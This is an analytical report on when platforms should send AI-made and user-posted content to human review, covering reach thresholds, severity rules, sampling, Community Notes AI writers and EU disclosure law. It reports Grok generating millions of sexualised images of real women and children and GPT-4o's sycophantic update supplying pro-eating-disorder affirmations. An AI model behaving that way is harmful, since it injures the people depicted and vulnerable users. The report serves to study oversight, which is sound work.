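Two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, give some idea of how much exposure happens when a platform waits to act. Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, analysed 100,000 users from each. In the 2022 trial, Nextdoor hid a comment once a member had reported it and a model had rated it as likely to deserve removal. Views of offensive comments fell by only 12%. The researchers think this was mainly because people had seen many comments before anyone reported them. In the trial that began in November 2023, a classifier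 scored posts and comments almost immediately after creation and hid the most toxic ones from the newsfeed. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%.

The gap probably exaggerates the benefit of acting early. The 2022 trial counted every reported comment as offensive, including those the model rated too mild to hide, so delay does not explain all of the shortfall. In the later trial, a toxicity score apparently determined both which posts were hidden and which counted as offensive, which would make a large reduction almost automatic. The trials also covered different content and countries, and neither used human reviewers to decide what to hide. Neither filter detectably changed how often people visited Nextdoor or how much they posted, offensive material included, so the only benefit these trials show from hiding such content is reduced exposure.

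No public study has directly compared reach-triggered review with review triggered by reports or classifiers on a live platform. The Facebook studies cannot serve as a baseline for review that ignores reach, because Facebook already used predicted views to rank at least some of its review queues.

A platform could run the missing experiment by randomly assigning posts either to its usual review queue or to one triggered by reach, with equal reviewer hours for each. It would then need to check a random sample of views from both groups, because comparing removals alone would miss violations that reviewers never found.

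## Harm that never reaches the threshold

The earlier model of a million outputs treats every view as equally harmful. That is generous to review by reach, because some items do most of their harm as soon as the first person sees them. A fuller formula for the harm of a violating item is

total harm = F + s × V

Suppose an item gets V views in total, each view does harm s, and the item also does harm F however many people see it. Review after T views can prevent at most s × (V − T), while a check before release can prevent all of the harm, including F. For example, suppose 30 pupils each view a fake nude picture of a classmate once, and F is as bad as 10,000 views. Review after 25 views could then prevent at most 5 views' worth of harm out of 10,030.

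The decision rule changes too, so a review before release is now worth its cost when p × (F + s × R) > c. At one cent per view, F in this example is $100. If a review costs 17 cents, a person should look at any such item with a p above 0.17%, even if nobody expects it to get another view. The constant that Meta adds to predicted views in its severity score has a similar effect.

Harm that never reaches the threshold is the strongest argument for checking outputs at generation. A company that runs a generator handles every output, whether the user publishes it, sends it to one friend or keeps it, and knows which account asked for it. A social media platform handles only what people upload, and a reach trigger flags only the uploads that enough people see.

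### Sexual images of people with small audiences

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on X, xAI's social network. A user can reply to someone's photo and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok posts the result in the same thread. In late December 2025, many users began asking it to undress women and children. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that the account posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

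The three New York Times reporters ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, one to find women and one to identify sexual images, and checked a selection by hand. They estimate that at least 41% of the full set, or 1.8 million images, were sexualised pictures of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, put the share at 65%, but it also counted men and children. Some of the pictures were consensual. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* notes that adult performers also asked Grok to undress them in their own photos.

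AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found public figures in only 6% of a separate set of more than 20,000 Grok images.

A reach trigger would probably have missed most of these images. *Grok in the Wild*, by Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, sampled Grok's public replies between August and November 2025 and counted their views after 48 hours. The median was 20 views and the mean was 147, and 95.2% of replies had no reposts. Given that mean, at most 14.7% of replies can have had 1,000 views or more, so a 1,000-view threshold would have missed at least 85% of them. The median suggests the real figure is probably much higher. Almost all of those replies were text, and sexual images may well have drawn more attention during a scandal. But even at 147 views each, 1.8 million images would have collected about 265 million views.

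These images could hurt the people depicted even when the audience was small, because an altered picture posted in reply to a woman's own photo is likely to reach people who follow her. One woman wrote "Immediately delete this" under such an image on 5 January.

Limits on generation reduced the number of images, which fell sharply after X restricted image requests to paying users on 8 January. On 14 January, according to DW, X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. Conger and colleagues report that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. Removing existing images was slower. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized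 images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the nonprofit's sample were still accessible on 15 January.

A blanket rule like this also stops performers who wanted their own pictures edited, because a classifier can't detect consent from a photo. That seems a minor loss compared with the harm.

The bigger weakness is that generation checks work only on generators that somebody controls. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) analyzes 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos collected from a request board on the forum 4chan over 41 days in early 2026. Users post a photo of someone, and others with the right software return a sexual version. Models that anyone can download and run without a safety filter produced most of the material. The Wan family of models, which needs only one photograph of the target, made 66.5% of the videos.

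In that collection, 55.8% of items showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies of other sites. The exact share is uncertain because the researchers' software for distinguishing celebrities from other people was right 88% of the time on a test set. Images of a single celebrity appeared in 38 threads, while images of private individuals rarely left the thread where someone had asked for them. A view threshold would therefore mostly catch images of celebrities. Taking down the tools doesn't help much either, because 63% of the sexual models shared through one archive were still available there after disappearing from their original host at least once.

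For images like these, the best remedy is a severity rule, which sends an item for removal or review because of what it shows, however few people have seen it. In May 2026 Ofcom, the UK regulator, recommended one in *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026). Under this rule, software computes a fingerprint of each upload, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of known intimate images. The hash stays nearly the same if someone crops or compresses the image. SWGfL's *Preventing and Responding to Intimate Image Abuse* (2026) says that platforms had until 30 September to put protections in place, and that those not using hashes must show that their alternative works.

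The method blocks repeat uploads of known images, which is the measure's purpose according to a government statement carried by Parallel Parliament (2026). A newly generated image is not yet known, so catching it requires a classifier at upload and a person to check doubtful cases.

Complaints are a weaker safeguard. From May 2026, the US Take It Down Act is due to give platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after someone reports it. Indicator objects that this puts the burden on victims instead of on the companies whose tools make the images. Cui and colleagues add that private individuals may never find out that the images exist, and so may be unable to report them.

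### A conversation with no audience

Police allege that in February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a town in western Canada, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account the previous June. Its software had flagged conversations describing gun violence over several days and passed them to staff. About a dozen employees discussed telling the police, The Decoder reports, but management decided against it because the company saw no "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

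A reach trigger would never have fired, because nobody published anything. The conversation only ever had one reader, so a lower threshold would not have triggered a review either. People noticed the account only because OpenAI scans private conversations for dangerous content.

But a person did review the account, so the case is not simply an argument for more checking. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, writes in a letter to Canada's minister for AI that reviewers looked for credible and imminent planning and did not find it. The company has since made its criteria more flexible, because a user planning violence may not mention the target, the means and the timing in a chat. Under the new criteria, it would have told the police. O'Leary also admits that, despite the ban, the attacker had a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI found only after police released the attacker's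 name.

Nobody can know whether a call to the police in June would have prevented an attack in February. The decision was also harder than it may seem. Suppose one in a million of a chatbot's 500 million users is planning serious violence, and software flags 90% of those 500 people and 0.1% of everyone else. That makes 450 dangerous users and about 500,000 harmless ones, including novelists and people who are angry or ill. If reviewers clear 99% of the harmless users and miss none of the dangerous ones, the police still get about 5,000 reports on harmless people, or about 11 for every real threat. Looser criteria catch more attackers but also lead police to visit more people who have done nothing.

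Blocking each dangerous reply at generation would not have solved this either. A refusal keeps information from the user but alerts nobody, and a single message about a shooting may be fiction. The evidence is in the account's history over several days. OpenAI had software scan every conversation and people read the worst accounts in full. That is probably the best arrangement, but it needs better criteria for referral and a better way to recognise banned users who return. It also reduces privacy, since staff read conversations that users thought were private.

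### Many small posts, one large audience

Suppose an operator publishes 1,000 false posts and each gets 900 views. If posts go to a reviewer only when they reach 1,000 views, none of these will be reviewed, although together they have 900,000 views. A single post with the same total would have gone to a reviewer at 1,000 views.

A platform can close part of this gap by adding up views across posts. The table assumes that the posts go up one after another and that a reviewer decides instantly and removes everything in the group, including later posts.

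| Source of the 1,000 posts | Views added up by | Views before review | Views prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account | Post | Never reviewed | 0 |
| One account | Account | 1,000 | 899,000 |
| 1,000 accounts, same clip | Account | Never reviewed | 0 |
| 1,000 accounts, same clip | Near-identical content | 1,000 | 899,000 |
| 1,000 accounts, each post reworded | Either | Never reviewed | 0 |

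If all the posts went up at once, most of their views could come before the reviewer had finished.

The view threshold for an account's total has to be higher than the one for a single post, or reviewers would have too many accounts to check. In the earlier model the average item gets about 8.5 views, so an ordinary account passes 1,000 views after about 118 posts. Reviewers can check a random sample of an account's posts instead of reading them all. If a fifth of the posts break the rules, a sample of ten will include at least one of them 89% of the time.

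Adding up reach by account works well against operators who reuse their accounts. Indicator reports that the Spanish fact-checkers Maldita found 37 TikTok advertisers with a record of breaking platform rules who ran at least 18,000 fraudulent ads on TikTok and Instagram between Black Friday and Christmas 2025. That is an average of almost 500 ads each, and one review per advertiser would have been enough. The method works badly against large networks of accounts, such as the 19,000 bots on X that the researcher Marc Owen Jones found promoting a Sudanese paramilitary force. A network of that size can reach 19 million views even if each account gets only 1,000.

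Generative AI makes the tactic in the last row of the table easier, because an operator can have it write new text for every post. Yang and Menczer, cited by Mei and colleagues, identified a malicious network on X that appeared to use ChatGPT for this. A platform then has to look for accounts that behave alike, such as by posting at the same times or promoting the same link, and add up views across the group.

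Between February and March 2026, the news site Malaysiakini tracked 22 TikTok accounts that posted AI-made videos of children and teenagers in sexualised clothes and poses. The accounts had 1.21 million followers, about 3,600 videos and over 10 million likes, according to Marketing-Interactive's *TikTok called out for lapses in AI content moderation* (2026). Neither outlet shows that the same people ran the accounts.

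The figures suggest that many of these videos should have qualified for human review individually, even though the harm looks thinly spread. The average video had about 2,800 likes. If one viewer in 20 liked it, it had 56,000 views, well past the 10,000 at which a former TikTok analyst said popular videos went to a moderator. A few hits may account for most of the likes, but many of the other videos could still have passed that threshold. Whether a moderator looked at any of them is not public. Towards the end of the investigation, seven accounts that were still active posted 225 videos in a month and got 40,000 likes, or about 180 per video. At the same ratio, those videos would average 3,600 views, and most would fall below the threshold.

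Complaints also failed at first. On 13 March, Malaysiakini (2026) reported the 17 accounts then active to TikTok. About half an hour later TikTok replied that it had found "no violations", and the videos were still up 78 hours after the reports. The outlet then complained to the Malaysian regulator, which says TikTok removed most of the reported content after the regulator and the company spoke. By 17 June only one account was still posting.

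Totals by account would have helped here mainly by giving reviewers better evidence. Some of the clips look innocent at first, and a tired moderator might approve one of a clothed teenager dancing. An account with 160 such clips is harder to excuse, especially when viewers leave sexual comments and the profile links to instructions for making more, as at least six profiles did in some form. The case isn't unusual. Euronews (2025) reported in December on a similar group that Maldita had found, with more than 20 accounts, 5,200 videos and almost 6 million likes.

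### The same fault in millions of chats

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulses. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays an example first reported by Bloomberg. A user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and the chatbot supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew".

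Each reply had one reader, so a trigger based on how many people read a reply would not have flagged any of them. But the release of the updated model was an amplification point, and OpenAI could predict its reach because it put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. If the updated model is treated as the output that needed review, the episode supports review by reach, as long as a person reviews the model before its release.

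OpenAI had people review the update before releasing it. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that every new version goes through automated tests, hands-on sessions with expert staff, and a trial with a small number of users. The automated test results looked good, though none of the tests measured flattery, and the trial users liked the new version. Some of the experts said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because the test and trial results were good.

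The rollout finished on 25 April. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI had recognized the problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it started restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. Users had the faulty model for up to five days.

The company's main remedy was to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good. It also promised tests for flattery and an early trial for users who want to give feedback. The first change matters most, because more reviewers would have made little difference if the company had overruled them too.

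Expert testing can also miss rare faults. If a model gives a dangerous answer in one chat out of 1,000, testers who hold 300 chats will miss it 74% of the time. They would need about 3,000 chats for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The flattery was common enough for a few testers to sense it, but a rare fault would show up only in wider use. A gradual release limits the damage. If 1% of 500 million users get an update first, 5 million people are exposed while the company looks for faults. OpenAI's trial shows that this helps only if someone reads the conversations critically, since users had rated the flattery highly.

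### What a random sample can find

Random sampling prevented almost no violating views in the earlier comparison, but it can measure a problem that no trigger is set up to catch. The Center for Countering Digital Hate drew 20,000 Grok images at random and found 101 sexualised images of children. Engadget gives a total of 4.6 million images for the period, which implies about 23,000 such images overall. Even if the group classified every image correctly, sampling error means the true number could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

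X could have learned most of this with far less work by reviewing a random sample of 500 images, which would take one person about four hours at 30 seconds each. By the nonprofit's estimate, about 325 of them would have been sexualised, with a 92% chance that at least one showed a child. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) cites a researcher's count of about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, so one reviewer could have found the pattern within an afternoon.

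From such a sample, a company can learn that a generator or a rule has failed, and fix that instead of chasing single posts.

The best way to draw the sample depends on the type of harm. Sampling by view, as Facebook does, would rarely pick up intimate images of private individuals, so sampling by item is better for those. Sampling by view is better for the 1,000 reworded posts. If the platform serves 100 million views that day, the posts' 900,000 views are 0.9% of the total, and a sample of 500 views has a 99% chance of including at least one of the posts. The reviewer still has to recognise an ordinary-looking post as part of a campaign.

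Sampling private chats raises the same privacy problem as scanning them, and in one respect it is worse, because the people whose chats are selected have given no cause for suspicion.

### Small languages and single targets

A threshold in absolute numbers protects large groups better than small ones. If reviewers check posts that reach 10,000 viewers, they will see a false rumour about a polling place long before it reaches a tenth of the speakers of a language with 50 million users on the platform. In a community of 50,000, the rumour could reach a tenth of the members, or 5,000 people, without being reviewed, and it could do just as much damage to that community's election.

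The platform can correct for this by setting the threshold as a share of each language's active users. At 1%, the rumour would go to a reviewer after 500 views in the small community and after 500,000 in the large one. But this only works if a reviewer who reads the language is on duty, and in Tonneau and colleagues' simulation, Twitter had too few moderators even for Arabic and Spanish.

Random samples have the same bias unless the platform draws them separately for each language. Of the requests to Grok that Mei and colleagues counted, 51% were in English and 2% were in Hindi. Reviewers need about 300 outputs in a given language to have a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects one in 100 of them. A sample drawn from all languages together would need 15,000 requests to include 300 in Hindi. Drawing 300 from each language requires far less review and keeps reviewers from spending nearly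 all their time on the largest languages.

Adjusting the review threshold for group size does not fully protect a single target. A forged picture that circulates among 30 classmates has reached everyone whose opinion the victim worries about, and a rule that counted views as a share of the school would still let the first classmates see it. Rules based on severity protect such people better, as does a complaint process that reviews intimate images first, whatever their view count.

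Protection also depends on who judges the items that do get reviewed. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) draws on judgments from 16,221 people in the United States about whether various comments should be removed. Several people judged each comment, so the researchers could compare the standards of groups defined by gender, race and sexual orientation. These standards differed, and when the researchers simulated removal decisions with different mixes of judges, communities underrepresented among the judges got less protection from comments they found toxic. The study does not cover languages, but it suggests that a lower threshold for a minority will help less if the reviewers come from the majority.

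### When a better count is enough

Counting views one item at a time can miss the harm done by small posts and faulty model updates. A platform can address this by counting views across an account, a group of near-copies or a whole release. This takes more work and fails against operators who disguise their posts well enough, but these cases don't refute the principle of reviewing what reaches many people.

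Review by reach doesn't work for intimate images and private threats, however views are counted. Even a threshold of one view lets an image reach its first viewer, and a private conversation has no audience to count. These harms need rules based on severity instead, as British law already provides. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists duties to keep users from encountering intimate image abuse and to minimise the time it stays up, and neither duty depends on a minimum number of viewers. The investigation concerns the Grok images and was still open in October.

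Checks at generation can miss harmful clips too. PixVerse, a video generator whose watermark appeared on some of the Malaysian videos, told Malaysiakini that it blocks any request combining a reference to a minor with sexual content. The watermark may be forged, but a clip can also get past such a rule if the request mentions nothing sexual. The maker may ask only for a girl dancing in a school uniform, and the sexual purpose becomes clear only from the account that collects the clips.

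A platform that uses both kinds of review has to make sure that one doesn't use up the reviewer time needed for the other. If an overloaded queue is ranked by expected views, popular clips will always come ahead of a severely harmful picture with 12 viewers. The platform can prevent this by adding a large enough constant to the ranking scores of severe cases, or by reserving part of the reviewers' day for them. Reserved hours are easier to audit, because a regulator can ask how many there were and whether reviewers spent them on severe cases.

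## Human review before AI-made material is published or promoted

Most of the platforms described so far publish first and review later, if at all. Some services reverse the order for AI-made material. People can generate as much as they like, but the result stays hidden, or out of recommendations, until it passes a check by people or software, depending on the service.

### Notes that AI writes and people rate

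Community Notes are short corrections that appear under posts on X. Volunteers write them and other volunteers rate them. A note becomes visible to everyone only if enough contributors "from different points of view" find it helpful, as X puts it.

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, proposed letting language models write notes alongside people, while only people would rate them. Three of the nine authors worked on Community Notes at X. The paper argued that readers trust a note because of the people who evaluated it, regardless of who drafted it, and that models could write faster and cover more obscure claims. It also warned of a "risk of rater overload", since models can write far more notes than volunteers can rate.

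X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. Outside developers can run one, but X limits how much it may submit. According to Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, the daily limit depends mainly on a hit rate:

hit rate = (notes rated helpful − notes rated not helpful) / all notes

The count leaves out recent notes that have neither a verdict nor ten ratings. An AI writer with a hit rate of 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one with a hit rate of 20% can submit the maximum of 500. Human writers average 10.4% helpful and 9.0% not helpful on comparable notes, and the difference is a hit rate of 1.4%. An AI writer with that hit rate could submit five notes a day.

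AI writers choose from posts that users have questioned, either by requesting a note or by asking X's chatbot Grok whether a post is true. The largest feed of these posts contains about 24,000 a day, which account for 8.1% of all post views on X. X withholds a note while volunteers rate it, which protects readers from bad AI notes. The post stays up and keeps spreading in the meantime, so when rating is slow, more people see a false post without a correction.

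### Agreement between people who usually disagree

A simple majority vote would let the larger political camp decide which notes appear. X instead fits a model to all the ratings, counting "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general level of ratings, and i_u is how generous rater u tends to be. The software infers the rater's viewpoint, f_u, from past ratings, and in practice this viewpoint closely follows the left-right divide. f_n is how much the note appeals to one viewpoint over the other. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness score, and X displays the note if this score is high enough.

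Suppose μ is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, and f_u is +1 for one camp and −1 for the other. All 90 raters from the first camp call a partisan note helpful, and all 10 from the second call it unhelpful. Setting f_n to 0.5 and i_n to 0 predicts every rating exactly, so the note's score is zero despite 90% approval. A second note also gets 90 helpful ratings out of 100, but 90% of each camp approves of it. Approval doesn't depend on viewpoint here, so f_n is 0 and i_n is 0.4.

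The model also pulls every score towards zero, and a note needs ratings to overcome that pull. In a simplified version, a note whose n ratings average m above the predicted level gets a score of

i_n = m × n / (n + λ)

where λ is the strength of the pull. If λ is 5, the second note would score 0.2 after five ratings and 0.36 after 45. In practice, Miller and colleagues report, a note needs about ten ratings to become visible and about five to earn a "not helpful" verdict.

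A high score means that people with different politics found a note helpful, not that it is true. Li and colleagues warned that a model trained to earn high ratings could learn to write notes that are persuasive but wrong. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97% of a set of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate, but it came out in 2024, before X let AI write notes.

### How much AI writes, and how well

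Eight AI accounts wrote between 5% and 10% of the notes visible each day, according to an early count in the Columbia Journalism Review. Indicator reported that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. By June, one system, the Community Writer, wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of visible ones. X's team runs it on Grok models, under the same limits as outside developers.

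The number of notes that become visible each day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. In June, 42% of posts with a visible note had no note proposed by a human, so many of them might have had no note without AI. Another 30% had no note proposed by AI.

Indicator objects that a project meant to involve many people now depends on a tiny group of bot operators, whose settings influence which topics and languages get notes. X replied that people clearly value the AI notes. Both points can be right, because raters can only approve or reject notes that have already been written.

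Two studies seem to disagree about whether AI or human notes are better. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* examines 31,464 AI notes from September 2025 to March 2026 and finds that 18.0% became visible, compared with 8.9% of human notes. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months, and 13.1% of its 1,614 notes became visible, compared with 18.0% of the human notes on the same posts.

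The R Street Institute's comparison is limited because its AI and human notes are on different posts. AI writers work from posts that users have already questioned, while people can also write about posts that hardly anyone sees. Li and Bakker compared notes on the same posts, but AI writers had to wait for enough users to flag a post, so 66% of the human notes came first. Human notes received a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for AI notes, and the scoring model favours notes with more ratings.

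Li and Bakker removed that head start by recalculating the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18. Centrist raters also rated them about 0.1 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. This advantage shrank towards both political extremes, and faster on the right.

This is fairly good evidence that AI notes are at least as acceptable to raters as human ones on the same posts. Their main weakness is judging whether a post needs a note. Raters gave "note not needed" as a reason in 50.6% of their "not helpful" ratings of AI notes, compared with 42.4% for human notes. In one case, the AI correctly identified the origin of a meme character but failed to recognize that the post was a joke.

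### Whether the raters keep up

Most notes never get a verdict. In the R Street Institute's data, 71.5% of AI notes and 79.5% of human notes still needed more ratings. Some had plenty of ratings but not support from both camps, while others had hardly any ratings. In June, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than the ten ratings they needed.

Yet volunteers gave about 33.6 million ratings to the 424,000 notes in the seven-month study, an average of 79 per note and nearly eight times the number a note needs. The shortage is therefore largely due to ratings being spread unevenly, because volunteers choose what to rate and a note on a popular post has far more potential raters. Community Notes thus partly allocates review by reach, although it has no formal reach threshold.

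Among notes that got a verdict, turnaround did not slow as AI writers joined. The median was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 for human ones, and by early 2026 both were close to five. But a post on Twitter gets half of its engagement within 24 minutes, by the estimate cited earlier, so even the faster verdicts come too late to reach most readers.

The R Street Institute also counts 304 ratings per visible AI note and 908 per visible human note, and concludes that AI notes use raters' time three times as efficiently. These figures probably overstate the difference in efficiency, because only about ten ratings are necessary and many of the rest change nothing, such as those that accumulate on early human notes under popular posts.

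The Community Writer limits the ratings it uses more directly. Its software first predicts which posts could earn a visible note, and drops those that too few people will see. It then drafts notes and filters out weak ones. Over four weeks in June, it drafted notes for posts about 240,000 times, counting repeat attempts, and submitted them about 40,000 times. Raters made a note visible in about 3,600 of those cases. The software also checks new ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem bound to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. As a result, the system's notes took up 22% of all ratings.

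In February 2026, X also tried giving people a larger role by introducing collaborative notes, which Grok drafts and then rewrites in response to contributors' suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, studied all 19,146 versions of these notes up to early May. The suggestions improved the drafts, but only 1.8% of collaborative notes were judged helpful, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of those written by people alone.

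A large part of the reason is that the notes received too few ratings. The median collaborative note had five raters, and each new version had to collect ratings from scratch. Only 40.9% of those who had rated the first version rated the second. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because 76.5% of the posts had no other note and may have been harder or less popular. Still, human editing improved the notes but used up rater attention that they needed to become visible.

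### What European law counts as human review

The European Union gives publishers a reason to review AI-written text but does not require them to. Under Article 50(4) of its AI Act, anyone who uses AI to generate or alter text "published with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest" must disclose that they did so. This duty does not apply if the text has "undergone a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

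The rule has applied since 2 August 2026, with no transition period. It also covers AI text generated before that date but published after it. The European Commission (2026) explained in guidelines dated 20 July how it interprets the rule's terms.

Text is "published" if a fairly large, open-ended number of unrelated people could read it. An article on a public website counts even if only a dozen people read it, because many more could. A message to a small closed group doesn't count, nor does a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the user who asked for it.

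Human review means someone with relevant knowledge deliberately examines the substance of the text and, at a minimum, checks its facts. A spell-check, an automated review or a cursory approval isn't enough. In one of the Commission's examples of failure, one AI system writes a site's articles, another edits them, and a human editor checks only the grammar. An AI-written safety warning meets the standard if a public official approves it before it goes out and the agency takes responsibility for it.

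The editor must also sign off after the AI system's last substantive change, or the exemption no longer applies. The publisher should state publicly who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them. Breaking the disclosure rule can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, although smaller firms face the lower of the two.

Ratings on Community Notes would probably not meet this standard, because volunteers rate helpfulness and don't have to check the facts or know the subject. X does mark notes from AI writers as AI-generated on the rating form and on each note's detail page.

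For publishers that put out a lot of text, labelling it is usually cheaper than reviewing it. If a site publishes 1,000 AI-written articles a day and a proper check of each takes 20 minutes, it would need about 42 people working eight hours a day, while labels cost almost nothing. Under Article 50(4), publishers are therefore likely to choose human review mainly where a label would put readers off. Its definition of review is still useful because it stops publishers from dropping the label after a token check.

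The law has no such exemption for deepfakes, which are realistic but false images, audio and video. The person or company using the AI must disclose them even if an editor has reviewed them thoroughly, although a lighter form of disclosure is enough for obvious satire, art or fiction.

### Camera effects, songs and video clips

Three other services have checked AI-made material before it reached a wider audience. Only one of them, the Sora video app, clearly used human reviewers, and it has closed.

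| Service | Who checks | What triggers the check | What happens by default | Published numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapchat Lenses | Software, then a content review by unspecified reviewers | A creator submits a Lens | The Lens stays offline until it passes | None in the guide for creators |
| Deezer | Software | Someone uploads a track | The track stays available, but a flagged one gets no recommendations | Over 42 million tracks excluded |
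| Sora (closed) | Software, and people for the gravest harms | Each prompt and clip; for people, a suspected serious harm | Clips that passed the software could appear in the feed | Test results for the classifiers |

The Easy Lens tool turns a written prompt into a Lens, a camera effect such as a mask that follows the user's face. Snap's *Content Rules and Moderation Guide* requires every Lens to pass a check of its technical data, an automated test on different phones, and a review against the Community Guidelines. Snap does not specify in the guide whether people or software do the last review, but it explicitly promises human moderators for Spotlight.

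Reviewing a Lens is efficient because one decision covers every picture that people later take with it. But the reviewer sees the Lens on only a few faces or scenes. The number of reviews also rises with the number of Lenses submitted, even if few people use each one, and prompts make Lenses easier to create.

Deezer, a French music streaming service, uses software to try to detect fully AI-generated tracks. According to TechCentral.ie, Deezer automatically removes the tracks it identifies from algorithmic recommendations and keeps them out of editors' playlists. Listeners can still search for and play them.

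The number of AI tracks uploaded each day rose from 10,000 in January 2025 to 60,000 a year later. By April 2026 it was almost 75,000, or 44% of uploads, according to Deezer (2026). Belfiore (2026) reports in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés* that the share had passed half by July. At three minutes a track, listening to 75,000 tracks would take about 470 people a full working day. Wendel (2026) reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that more than 42 million tracks have been excluded since the detection tool launched.

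AI music makes up only 1% to 3% of streams, and Deezer credits its own measures for this. It also classed 85% of those streams in 2025 as fraudulent, so genuine listening to AI tracks is less than half a percent of all streams. Exclusion probably contributes to the low share, but comparing it with AI music's share of uploads is misleading, because streams are spread over decades of older music and most new tracks would attract few listeners anyway.

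Leaving a track out of recommendations doesn't stop people from finding it. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) cites company data showing that 57% of people have fully AI-generated music in their playlists, while 74% of streaming users think they have none. Deezer plans to add a switch before the end of 2026 that lets users hide such music from their searches.

Deezer's filter also sorts tracks by how they were made rather than by whether they are harmful, so a harmless AI song and one uploaded for fraud both lose their recommendations. So does a musician's recording if the detector mistakes it for AI. Deezer could supplement the filter with review by reach, having a person check any excluded track that becomes popular through searches and shared playlists. This would correct the errors that affect the most listeners.

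Sora's app and website closed on 26 April 2026, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, and the company scheduled developers' access to end on 24 September. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted to concentrate its staff and computing power, and that Sora used a great deal of the latter. Users could make a clip with little effort, but the computing was costly for OpenAI.

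### Reviewer load as generation gets cheaper

The human time that any of these services needs is

reviewer hours = items generated × share that people review × hours per item

As AI material becomes cheaper to generate, the number of items grows. To keep total review time steady, a service has to send a smaller share of items to human reviewers or have them spend less time on each.

The R Street Institute assumes that each rating of a Community Note takes 1.5 minutes, so the ten ratings a note needs take 15 minutes, thirty times as long as the half-minute review in earlier examples. At that rate, volunteers would spend 10,000 hours giving ten ratings to each of the Community Writer's 40,000 submissions, or 60,000 hours if they rated all 240,000 drafts. The filters pass about 17% of drafts. If drafting grew tenfold, they could pass only 1.7% without adding to the raters' work.

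Stricter filtering also discards more of what people would have wanted. The largest feed contained 73.4% of the posts that got a visible note from a human writer, but the software's selection of promising posts contained only 55.8% of them. The software had dropped about a quarter of the posts in the feed on which a note proved worthwhile, although it could reconsider them if more users asked for one.

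X can measure that loss only because people can still write a note on any post, regardless of the software's assessment. Deezer does not routinely send any of its AI tracks to human reviewers, so their workload stays near zero however many tracks arrive, but Deezer gets no comparable evidence about which tracks it has wrongly excluded. Reviewing a random sample of the excluded tracks would provide some evidence, and the sample would not need to grow with the number of tracks.

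## What takes the place of reach when AI agents act

A platform can use views to trigger human review because they build up gradually, software can count them, and removing a post prevents further views. When a harmful post passes 1,000 views, the platform learns that it is spreading, and much of its potential audience may not have seen it yet.

Many of an agent's actions have none of these properties. Suppose an agent pays a $4,000 invoice, deletes a folder of customer records and files a report with the police. The payment goes from nothing to $4,000 in one step, so a reviewer can't watch it grow. Software can count dollars, files and reports, but it has no common unit for them. A threshold of 1,000, whatever the unit, would flag the deletion of 1,200 temporary files and miss the police report. Once the agent has acted, there is no further spread for a reviewer to stop.

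In the earlier decision rule, a review was worth its cost when p × s × R > c, where R was the number of views still to come. After a payment, nothing is still to come. The review therefore has to happen before the action, and it is worth its cost when

p × D × (1 − u) > c

Here p is the probability that the action is wrong, and D is the damage if it is. u is the share of that damage that somebody will later notice and undo, and c is the loss from stopping to ask, including the delay.

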